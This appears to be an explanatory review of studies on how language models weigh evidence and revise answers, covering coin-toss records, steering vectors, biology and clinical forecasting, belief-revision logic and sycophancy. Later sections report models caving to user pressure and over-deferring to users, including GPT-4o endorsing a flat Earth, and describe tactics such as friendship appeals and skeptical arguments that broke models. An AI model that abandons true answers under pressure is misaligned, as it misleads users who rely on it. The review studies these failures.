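The written count determined the answer even when it was wrong. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that had 27, and answered 41% instead of 42%. In 183 responses, Qwen3.8-27B made a miscount that would change the result, and 179 of its answers followed the miscount. After a record of 64 tosses, the three models gave exactly the right answer only 64% to 79% of the time, mostly because they miscounted. A slight miscount changes the estimate much less than treating 64 tosses as nine does.

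This improvement makes it harder to blame the earlier errors on a misunderstanding of the task. The models could combine the evidence correctly, but often did not when they had to answer immediately. Similarly, in the experiment on medical trials, GPT-5.5 recognized which papers shared a trial but did not use that knowledge in its assessment. The models could not determine by reasoning how much weight a reported rate deserved, because a report has no tosses to count. They used several methods, and on average gave the rate as much weight as 3 to 9 tosses.

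Three proprietary models did better than most of the open ones. They answered in a somewhat different format, so the weights in this table are not strictly comparable with those above.

| Model | Record of 64 tosses | Summary of 64 tosses | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 67–72 | 39–49 | Switched off |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 58–59 | 59–64 | Switched off, but the model still used some on 5% of prompts |
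| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 | Lowest setting |

Each range covers the two questions. Claude's reasoning cannot be switched off, and Claude reasoned on 98% of prompts, which may explain its accuracy. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini can weigh a record about correctly without writing out a visible count. Their developers don't disclose how they work, so outsiders can't tell whether the models count internally. GPT-6 Sol still moved too far after a summary, even though the summary included the counts.

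These differences matter for products that replace a long conversation with a short summary to save space. A summary may preserve a model's current answer but make the model too ready or too reluctant to change it later. Stating how much evidence the summary is based on helps only if the model uses that information.

### Answers installed without evidence

Researchers can also change a model's answer without changing the text by adding a pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. Li and colleagues calculated the difference between a model's average activity after records with 75% heads and its average activity after records with 25% heads. They added that difference once, at the end of a record of sixteen tosses, to push the prediction up or down.

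In Llama and Qwen3-8B, steering changed the prediction about as much as a real difference between records would have. But after sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen3-8B. When the change came from real records, 42% to 43% of it remained, compared with the 53% that Bayes' rule would preserve. A passage about a town library, the same length as the new tosses, did not remove the steered change, so the new evidence must have undone it, not the extra text alone.

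In one sense, dropping the steered answer was correct, because nothing in the models' input supported it. The steering effect was more persistent in Qwen3.8-27B. When the researchers steered the last sixteen positions, 40% of the change survived the new tosses, compared with 29% for real records. This may be because most of the model's layers carry forward a running internal state, but the model also differs from the other two in size and generation. If researchers instead keep steering at every position, the log-odds shift by an amount that new tosses don't remove.

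The researchers tried to give a record of eight tosses more weight by adding the difference between long and short records to it, but this failed. Judging by Llama's next-word probabilities, the short record still counted as only 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for a real record of 64.

### Do models keep a tally?

Li and colleagues propose that these models estimate the rate again from the text in view each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence. On this account, how firmly a model holds a belief depends on what it recovers from that text. This would explain why the form of the evidence and the wording of the question matter so much, why steered answers are fragile, since no text supports them, and why written counts help.

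They tested the idea in Llama by hiding the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from all processing after the record. Llama had still processed the last sixteen tosses with the earlier ones in view, so a tally stored along the way could have survived. But the record's effect on the prediction fell to 34% of what it had been, and its weight fell to 29%, from 14.4 tosses to 4.2. Hiding only the first sixteen tosses made no clear difference to either measure.

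This is good evidence that Llama needs to look back at the tosses themselves. It is weaker evidence about the other models, because the researchers ran this test only on Llama. It also doesn't rule out every kind of tally, since a model could reread the tosses and then store their number separately from their proportion. The failed attempts to install weight are evidence against that, but they covered only a few of the ways a model might store it.

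Before testing the three middle-sized models, with 27 to 32 billion parameters, Li and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on the smaller ones. Two predicted that the question and the form of the evidence would affect the weight, and these held in five of six cases. The other five predicted the particular pattern of those effects, and these held in only three of the eight cases the team could evaluate. The general claim that form and wording matter is therefore better supported than any detailed account of how they matter.

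Rereading the evidence for each answer can be reasonable. Someone who goes through a pile of receipts each time they need the total can be as accurate as someone who keeps a ledger. These models are at fault because they reread the same evidence and got different results depending on how it was written down or how the question was asked.

### What an imaginary coin leaves out

The coin in these experiments has no history that a model could have memorized, so the tosses can't conflict with a memorized fact. The closest substitute for such a fact is what the model expects before it sees any tosses. For a reader who considers every rate equally likely, that starting expectation carries as much weight as two tosses. In Llama's stated estimates it carried the weight of 887 tosses, and in Qwen3.8-27B's about 7. Llama may strongly expect coins to be fair, but its stated estimates also hardly responded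 to long records, so it may just make poor use of tosses listed in order.

We also can't simply convert confidence in a memorized fact into a number of tosses, because a fact such as the year the Eiffel Tower opened is not a rate that a model estimates from repeated trials. The amount of evidence does matter for such facts when a source's reliability is uncertain, because a reader who has checked a website once should revise their opinion of it more after one error than a reader who has checked it a hundred times.

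Li and colleagues suggest an experiment that would come closer to testing learned beliefs. Researchers would train two copies of a model to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability. They would then give both copies the same contradicting evidence and compare how quickly each changed its prediction.

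## Weighing laboratory results: updates measured against real outcomes

Laboratory results, unlike coin tosses, seldom come with a known likelihood ratio, so nobody can say exactly how much one result should change a reader's belief. But if a model makes thousands of predictions about things scientists have already measured, an experimenter can check its updates against those measurements. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) did this with biology in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*

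### Predicting one experiment from others

Their benchmark has 96,000 hypotheses for training models and 6,000 more for testing them. The hypotheses concern whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell, whether a type of cancer cell needs a particular gene, or whether a genetic variant affects a trait. The model receives up to 16 results, some related to the hypothesis and some not, but never the measurement that settles it. It then outputs the probability that the hypothesis is true.

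One hypothesis was that the cancer drug encorafenib increases the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. The model saw six results. The drug had lowered the gene's activity in lung cancer cells and raised it by a similar amount in skin cancer cells. A different drug had no clear effect in the stomach cells, and the other three results were irrelevant. The hidden measurement confirmed the hypothesis, but the six results alone gave little reason to become confident either way.

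To track each update, Igoe and colleagues gave the models 768 of the test hypotheses 17 times each, once with each number of results from 0 to 16. Each prompt was separate, so a model never saw its earlier answers. The answer with no results is the model's prior, since it can come only from training. This prior is usually a general expectation about drugs and genes rather than a memorized fact, so the experiment is a better test of how much models update than of how they abandon memorized facts.

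### A scale for the size of an update

Igoe and colleagues measured each update by its weight of evidence, using a unit called the deciban that the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good introduced:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(odds after the result ÷ odds before it)

Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, and about three decibans double them. The travel page that favored 1887 by 19 to 1 had a weight of almost 13 decibans. This weight describes a single update, whereas the weight of a belief in the coin-toss experiments was a number of tosses.

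Suppose a model moves from 50% to 80% after reading a result. Its odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, which is about 6 decibans. If that is the right size, hypotheses should have four times the odds of being true after such an update as after an update of about zero from the same starting probability. The researchers sorted each model's updates into five groups by size and made this comparison for each group. They then fitted a slope, β:

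difference in the odds of being true (in decibans) = β × difference in the size of the update (in decibans)

A β of 1 means that the model's updates were the right size on average. A β below 1 means that it overreacted, and a β above 1 means that it underreacted. Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, had a β of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning first. For example, when it moved by 6 decibans, from 50% to 80%, the outcomes justified a move of only about 0.8 decibans, to about 54%.

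All seven model versions tested had a β below 1. Igoe and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 at a high reasoning level, and their values fell between 0.13 and 0.89. The direction of the updates was much better. On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results, lowered it after opposing ones, and changed it little after inconclusive ones.

Part of the apparent overreaction is probably random variation. A language model can give slightly different probabilities in response to the same prompt, and the researchers recorded only one answer per prompt in this test. Some of the measured updates were therefore unrelated to the new result, which pushes β toward zero. Random variation is also a fault, but a different one from overreacting to a result. Averaging several answers to each question would have helped separate the two.

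### Why good rankings came with poor probabilities

The Brier score measures the overall accuracy of the probabilities. It is the average of (*p* − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Half the hypotheses were true, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The table also gives the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen true hypothesis than to a randomly chosen false one. The last column applies each β to the move from 50% to 80%. Ibis0 is Igoe and colleagues' name for the versions of Qwen3 that they trained further.

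| Model | Brier score | Ranks true above false | β | Move justified by the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 50% | – | – |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 66% | 0.13 | 50% to 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 74% | between 0.13 and 0.89 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% | between 0.13 and 0.89 | – |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 77% | 0.89 | 50% to 77% |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 82% | 0.41 | 50% to 64% |

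Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell more likely hypotheses from less likely ones, but their Brier scores were somewhat worse than they would have been from always answering 50%. Their probabilities were generally too low. If half the hypotheses were true, a model that always answered 20% would score 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

The models' low probabilities may have been reasonable given the information in the prompt. In the drug data, only about 9% of measurements show a significant effect, and the cell needs the gene in only about 10% of the tested pairs of gene and cell line. The researchers selected hypotheses so that half were true, but the standard prompt did not mention this. A model that accounted for how rare such effects are would start with low probabilities and score worse as a result. Claude did beat the constant forecast on genetic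 variants, with a score of 0.202, and those hypotheses came from a catalog of mostly positive findings.

Telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities only slightly and made their rankings worse. Rescaling each model's probabilities using known outcomes worked better, lowering Claude's Brier score to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 0.206. The models' poor scores therefore came mostly from how they scaled their probabilities, not from an inability to tell good hypotheses from bad ones.

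A low initial probability can't explain the low values of β, because β compares updates that start from similar probabilities. A model can start with the wrong probability, update it by the wrong amount, or do both.

### Training a model to move by the right amount

Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster its best average score when it states its true probability. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. If a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while an overly cautious 50% gives 0.25 and an exaggerated 100% gives 0.30.

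The training rewarded each probability separately, not the change from one to the next. Even so, β rose from 0.13 to 0.89 in the version that answers without reasoning, the only model whose margin of error for β included 1. But the 0.89 excludes every case where the model repeated its previous probability, which it did after 68% of the results. Repeating it was often right, since 88% of the results in the drug data were inconclusive. It is therefore unclear from this figure whether the model also ignored some results that should have changed its estimate.

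The classifier, a version that outputs a number directly instead of as text, had the best Brier score and the best ranking, yet it overreacted much more than the version with a β of 0.89. One reason is that a forecast can be accurate before any evidence arrives. On genetic variants, the classifier gave the truth an average probability of 73% before seeing any results, and 16 results raised that by only 5 percentage points. Its training had taught it a lot about which variants matter, which improves forecasts without improving updates. For the same reason, a high score on a set of factual questions doesn't show that a model weighs documents well.

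Some of what the models learned applied only to the data they were trained on. The researchers also trained classifiers on two of the three kinds of hypothesis and tested them on the third. These classifiers kept most of the improvement in how well their probabilities matched actual frequencies, but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. The improvement in matching frequencies may have carried over only because half the hypotheses in each collection were true, so a model that had learned to center its answers on 50% would have done better on all three.

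Better probabilities didn't automatically lead to better decisions either. The trained model without reasoning chose no better than untrained models when asked directly which experiment would be most informative. A program that used the classifier's probabilities to calculate the expected information from each experiment did much better. Its first choice gained about 2.5 times as much information as Claude's, but that measure favors the program because it is based on how much the result reduced the same classifier's uncertainty. Counting only movement toward the truth, the program was slightly ahead of Claude.

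### Order, relevance and opposing results

To test whether order affected the updates, Igoe and colleagues placed one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten results, keeping the other nine in a fixed order. They also copied a supporting result and reversed the effect in the copy. They showed a model each result alone and then both together, and compared the update from the pair with the sum of the two separate updates.

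| Model | Extra effect when the result came first (decibans) | Gap between the pair and the sum (decibans) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 4.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |

The effects of order were small. Even the classifier's 1.01 decibans would move a probability only from 50% to about 56%, and Claude's slight preference for later results amounts to less than two percentage points. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, moving a passage had a much larger effect on a Llama 2 model. Reasoning before answering moved both Qwen3 and Ibis0 about half a deciban away from favoring the first result.

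The test with opposing results is harder to interpret. Under Bayes' rule, a reader can add two weights of evidence only if the results are independent, given whether the hypothesis is true. Two reports of the same experiment with opposite outcomes suggest that something went wrong, and a careful reader might discount both. A gap of one or two decibans could therefore be reasonable, but a gap of 7.5, which changes the odds almost sixfold, is more likely to come from confusion.

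Biologists had also ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance, and the models only partly agreed with them. When judging whether cancer cells need a gene, the models mostly gave more weight to the more relevant results. In the drug data, however, Claude put too much weight on summaries of a drug's effect on all genes, and every model gave too little weight to other drugs that work in the same way. The mismatches could reflect a failure of receptivity or, as Igoe and colleagues point out, a fault in the biologists' ranking.

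### Hospital records

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a mechanical ventilator. The main model, a small version of Qwen3, estimated each patient's risk of needing one within 24 hours, then estimated it again as the patient's condition changed.

Zeng and Zhang also altered the breathing measurements to see how the model's estimate would change. Strong signs of worsening raised the estimated risk by 45 percentage points on average, while matching signs of improvement lowered it by only 26. Smaller changes in the measurements produced smaller updates. Neutral information changed nothing, and repeated information changed the estimate by less than one point. The model thus kept its estimate nearly steady when it received no new relevant information, which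 many models in earlier experiments failed to do.

Zeng and Zhang still found a stronger response to bad news for moderate and strong evidence after they adjusted for how far the estimate could rise or fall. This difference may not be a mistake, because a drop in oxygen could be better evidence that a patient will need a ventilator than an equal rise is evidence that the patient won't. The altered measurements didn't belong to any real patient, so there were no outcomes to check the sizes of these updates against.

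The unaltered records had known outcomes, which show a clearer problem. An earlier estimate can be useful if it reflects records that are no longer in view, but when the model also saw its own previous estimate, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. In a second group of patients, seeing the previous estimate slightly improved the model's ranking of patients by risk but made its individual probabilities worse. The model was poor at the task to begin with, ranking patients only a little better than chance.

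### Consistency with a model's own probabilities

An experimenter can also test updates without knowing any outcomes, by checking whether a model's probabilities are consistent with Bayes' theorem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) reports this test for models of different sizes. In one example, a speaker's favorite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers."

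They first measured the probability a model assigned to that sentence after each author's name. The ratio of these two probabilities is the model's likelihood ratio. They then measured how much the sentence changed the model's odds for Austen over Shakespeare. Bayes' theorem requires the odds to change by a factor equal to the likelihood ratio.

Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the logarithms of the two ranged from 0.48 in a very small GPT-2 model to 0.74 in a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. Larger models almost always did better than smaller ones in the same family. But the updates were much too small, which a correlation does not measure. The slope was between 0.30 and 0.48, and even at the highest slope, a sentence that should have multiplied the odds by four would only have doubled them.

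A slope below 1 here means that a model moved too little, whereas a β below 1 means that it moved too much. The two findings are compatible because Imran and colleagues compared updates with the model's own likelihoods, while Igoe and colleagues compared them with real outcomes. Imran and colleagues also tested different models, all without further training to follow instructions and none much above 15 billion parameters. They suspect that the small updates were related to how improbable their evidence sentences were as text.

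Their test can't show whether the likelihoods are sensible. A model that thought Shakespeare's readers were especially fond of social observers could still pass by reasoning consistently from that belief. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took the strength of the evidence from outside the model being tested. They used testimony from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Another language model rated how strong each piece of testimony was, though people largely agreed with its ratings. Large models' beliefs about guilt correlated moderately with the Bayesian answer.

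Size doesn't guarantee that a model will use evidence well. In another part of *BayesBench*, models used a series of film ratings to infer what type of viewer someone was, then predicted that person's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions weren't reliably better.

### Rules for beliefs without probabilities

Logicians have developed a different standard, which treats belief as all or nothing. The AGM model is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that the model represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. These are four of the model's six basic rules for adding a new sentence, applied to a reader who learns that the Eiffel Tower opened in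 1887.

| Rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The reader believes the new sentence | The tower opened in 1887 |
| Consistency | The new beliefs don't contradict each other, unless the new sentence contradicts itself | The reader gives up 1889 |
| Inclusion | The reader adds only the new sentence and what follows from it together with the old beliefs | The reader doesn't also decide that the tower is in Lyon |
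| Vacuity | If the new sentence contradicts nothing, the reader keeps every old belief | A reader with no view about the year loses no beliefs |

*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, tested seven models on these and related rules in 2,400 synthetic scenarios. The models usually obeyed Success and Consistency but systematically broke Inclusion and a rule that unrelated beliefs should stay the same. When new information arrived repeatedly, they kept using statements that later information had withdrawn and dropped statements that it had not affected. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were better at a single revision but got worse faster over several.

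The results for unrelated beliefs can show whether a model that corrects the opening year also changes its answer about the architect. A test that tracks the probability of only one claim can't detect this. But AGM can't measure the size of an update because, as *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) notes, theories of this kind represent only full belief. They can't distinguish between a reader whose confidence in 1889 falls from 90% to 32% and one whose confidence falls from 90% to 5%.

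Success is a poor standard for doubtful documents because it requires a reader to accept any new information. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of research on belief change, lists this complete deference among the criticisms of AGM. A model that always followed Success would believe the advice to put glue on pizza. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost always followed a single false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's study, came close to a perfect score on Success. High Success scores in *AGM-Bench* may be appropriate if its scenarios give no reason to doubt the new statement, but they are not evidence that a model can judge a source.

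One way to defend the rule is to change what the reader accepts. A reader who opens the travel page can be certain that *the page gives 1887*, and can safely accept that sentence. The rule then does no harm, but it no longer answers the original question of when the tower opened.

Other logicians have dropped the rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several alternatives that let a reader reject new information. In Makinson's screened revision, the reader rejects anything that conflicts with certain core beliefs. In selective revision, the reader can accept part of a claim, for example that the tower opened in the 1880s, while rejecting the exact year. In credibility-limited revision, the reader accepts a sentence only if it belongs to a set of credible ones. A model reading an unfamiliar web page would still need evidence about the source to work out which sentences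 belong in that set.

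## Advice and pressure: changing an answer when little or no evidence is given

Chatbot users often dispute an answer without supplying a document or a result. They may report that someone else disagrees, ask whether the model is sure, or insist that the answer is wrong. These objections are weak evidence or none at all, so a model that responds to evidence should lower its confidence only slightly or not at all.

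### Advice of known reliability

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured such changes against an exact standard. A model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option, rescaled so that its confidence roughly matched how often it was right. They then asked again in a second prompt that varied in three ways:

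- The prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".
- A second language model, which did not really exist, agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer replaced by "xx".
- The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%.

Because there are only two options and the adviser's accuracy is known, Bayes' rule determines the right final confidence. Suppose a model is 75% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds that the model is right fall from 3:1 to 9:7, so it should end up about 56% confident and keep its answer. As with the film directors, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

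The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence that Bayes' rule requires.

| Adviser | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer given | Hidden | +0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
| No answer given | Shown | +21.0 | +14.4 | +13.6 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
| Disagrees | Shown | +8.6 | +0.7 | −25.0 |
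| Agrees | Hidden | +5.1 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Agrees | Shown | +9.0 | +6.9 | +4.7 |

The models became too confident when they saw their own first answer, and they lost far too much confidence when the adviser disagreed. In Gemma 3 27B, these two errors almost exactly canceled when both were present, so its response to disagreement would have looked nearly perfect in a test that always displayed the first answer.

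### Why one's own answer is not new evidence

When a model is asked the same question again, its first answer gives it no new evidence. The model produced that answer using the same parameters and the same question, so everything that supported it is still available. Given what the model already knows, it would have produced that answer whether or not the answer was true, which means the answer's likelihood ratio is 1.

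A model that treats its own answer as testimony counts the same knowledge twice. If it is 75% confident and treats the answer as a report from a witness who is right 75% of the time, its odds rise from 3:1 to 9:1, which is 90% confidence. People can make a similar mistake with a chatbot. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who shares a hunch and receives examples that the chatbot generated by assuming the hunch was right. If the user takes them for independent evidence, each example makes the user more confident but no closer to the truth.

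An earlier answer can be evidence when the reasons behind it are no longer available to the model, as might happen if the model reasoned at length before answering. That doesn't apply to Gemma, which answered immediately both times.

Kumaran and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. When they replaced Gemma's answer to a trivial question about even numbers with the wrong one, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, so it was not just copying. The effect also disappeared when they attributed the displayed answer to a different language model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden, compared with 13.1% and 32.5% in the main experiment. The prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have made its answer easier to discard. Still, a tendency to keep one's own answer could help explain why Claude followed a false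 sentence less often after committing to an answer in Jeripity Venkata's study.

### Too much weight on disagreement

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed that answer 85.0% of the time if the adviser disagreed. On average, its confidence fell 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule required after disagreement and rose 1.1 times as much as required after agreement. These ratios become very large when the correct change is tiny, so the 30-point gap in the table is a safer measure of the error.

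When the adviser was right 70% of the time, Gemma should have kept any answer it was more than 70% sure of, but it switched more often than not unless it was at least 96% sure. The threshold was 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 77% for one with 50% accuracy. At 50%, the adviser's disagreement was no evidence and should not have changed Gemma's answer.

Gemma did respond to the figures, switching more often when the adviser was more accurate and when its own confidence was lower. It adjusted in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made the models too deferential. People make a related error without such training. In *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025) reanalyzed data from 176 people who judged the average color of eight shapes. They found that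 the shapes conflicting with a person's choice affected that person's confidence too much.

These models are now old, and the task was narrow. The prompt also told the model it could change its answer if it wanted, which may have sounded like a hint.

### When an objection is evidence

A model usually isn't told how accurate a real user is, but the user's objections can still be informative. Suppose users object to 60% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. An objection is then three times as likely when the answer is wrong, so a model that was 90% confident should drop to 75%. If the same user repeats the objection more forcefully, the model's confidence should change little or not at all, because people who are sure of a mistake also repeat themselves.

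Pressure is anything that pushes a model to change its answer without making the new answer more likely to be true. Displeasure, flattery and threats to end the conversation are usually pressure. They are not evidence, just as a reward for believing that the sky is green is not evidence that it is green.

The question "Are you sure?" is harder to classify. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this question alone changed 4% to 11% of models' answers. It provides no evidence when someone asks it after every answer, but it can still be a good reason to check one's work, which may reveal a mistake. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a study of small models, caving in and correcting errors went together when replies were cut off before the models could finish reasoning. When the models had more room to reason, the two no longer went together,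 and correction became the larger effect in most of the settings tested.

Models also sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. GPT-4o did so 35% of the time when Kumaran and colleagues hid its first answer and gave it no advice. To account for such changes, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection. Eleven recent models judged whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly. In the replays with an objection, the user either expressed the opposite opinion or only questioned the model's verdict. The table shows how much more often the models changed their verdicts after each kind of objection than without one.

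| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Across the models, susceptibility to one kind of message was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other. A single score for how easily a model changes its answer therefore depends on which kind of message the experimenter used.

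Some of the changes in verdict were reasonable. The effect of a stated opinion was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own verdicts had been nearly evenly split than on those where they had all agreed, and an unsure model should be easier to sway. Other changes were harder to defend as responses to reasons. When Huang and Zhang inserted a justification after the model's first verdict, some models became slightly more likely to keep that verdict under pressure. Filler of the same length, which claimed careful thought but contained no argument, gave much of the same protection. If the models had kept their verdicts because of the reasons in the justification, the filler should not have had this effect.

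### Separating updating from sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with a user's views more than is justified. Counting changed answers isn't enough to measure it, because the count doesn't show how much change was justified. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the justified part by comparing how a model responds to a view from the user with how it responds to the same view from someone else.

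They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as that a negotiation would end in a deal or that people in a given country would accept some behavior. Each model answered with no opinion in the prompt, then with a line stating that a named person believed the outcome would occur, then with the same line in the user's own voice ("I believe"). If an opinion is evidence, a stranger's should count too. Only the further change when the opinion becomes the user's counts as sycophancy:

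sycophantic shift = log odds with the user's opinion − log odds with the third party's opinion

In this table, the last column applies the sycophantic shift to a probability of 50%, taking the logarithms as natural ones.

| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Further shift for the user's | Effect of the further shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 50% to 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 50% to 65% |
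| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 50% to 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 50% to 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 50% to 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 50% to 52% |

The comparison matters most for GPT-4o mini, whose total shift toward the user's opinion was about five times the part specific to the user. The usual method would therefore have greatly exaggerated its sycophancy. The two Llama models shifted a lot toward the user's opinion but hardly at all toward a stranger's.

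A stranger is an imperfect control because the user may know more about the situation than someone known only by name, in which case some of the further shift is justified. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning only a supporter of the outcome may also hint at what the user thinks, in which case the first column includes some sycophancy.

BASIL's second measure, like Imran and colleagues' test, checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Even with no opinion in the prompt, they were badly inconsistent, with a typical error of 20 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding the user's opinion changed that error by no more than about six points.

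The calculation behind this second measure includes the facts of the case but not the opinion, so it gives the opinion no weight. A model that sensibly moved a little toward a well-informed user would therefore score worse. Atwell and colleagues also report that sycophancy increased the error when a model's estimate had been too high and usually reduced it when the estimate had been too low. The first finding is true by definition, because raising an estimate that is too high always increases its error.

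They then trained the smallest Llama on its most consistent answers. The shift specific to the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third party rose from about zero to 0.66. The model had mostly learned to treat a third party like the user, rather than to be more skeptical of opinions.

The probabilities in BASIL call for some caution because the models stated them in words. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models how confident they were in an answer and later had them decide whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A model that states a higher probability after hearing the user's opinion may therefore have become more willing to give the answer without judging it more likely to be right.

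### Less sycophancy or less updating?

If sycophancy is a wish to please, a model should agree with the user less often when the user can't see its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. A user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. The models also followed the same claim more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose.

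Shapira and colleagues conclude that models defer to users for much the same reason that they accept information from documents, and that they give unsupported assertions too much weight. A neutral third party's unsupported claim had less effect than a user's, so users do have some extra influence, which agrees with BASIL.

A model can have a low rate of sycophancy because it is generally reluctant to change its answers. On a mixture of questions that the models had first answered correctly and incorrectly, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a source described as trustworthy made the same suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Sonnet accepted too much from users, but Opus treated users and trustworthy sources almost the same. Opus may have been more confident in its first answers, which would justify some of its resistance. But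 differences in confidence between models can't explain why instructions that warned a model against deferring to the user, without mentioning other sources, also made that same model less willing to accept corrections from those sources.

### Pressing models to deny plain facts

A model can reasonably be unsure about advice on an obscure city. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, instead chose five claims that are clearly false: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. They tried to talk eight models available in October 2025 into each claim, then did the same with eight successors in February 2026. They never offered evidence for the claims.

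Sokol and colleagues appealed to friendship in some of their messages, for example by telling the model that partners must trust each other. In others, they made the skeptical argument that the model didn't really know anything because it had learned everything from data it couldn't check. They also used the model's earlier concessions against it or criticized its style of arguing. They counted a surrender when a model either endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgment about the true one. Merely admitting some uncertainty did not count.

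The October models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all gave in to pressure, typically within three to eight turns. Appeals to friendship were enough to change their answers. After one such appeal, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat and described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp.

Some of the February models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were much harder to sway. They rejected the idea that friendship requires agreement, pointed out the contradiction the user was trying to create, and held their position when the user threatened to leave. General skepticism was more effective. The models first conceded an abstract point, such as that their confidence is "merely distributional weight", then applied it to particular facts, and finally withdrew the fact in question. The most resistant models gave way only after the researchers began to describe and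 criticize their habits of argument.

The design can show that it is possible to make a model surrender, but not how often it would. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded a surrender if it happened in any of the five, so a model that surrendered once is counted the same as one that surrendered every time. Their summary also groups a model that declared the Earth flat with one that only suspended judgment. They give conflicting accounts of whether a conversation ended at the first surrender or always ran for 20 turns, so the number of turns is a rough guide at best. They also did not try the same messages on people.

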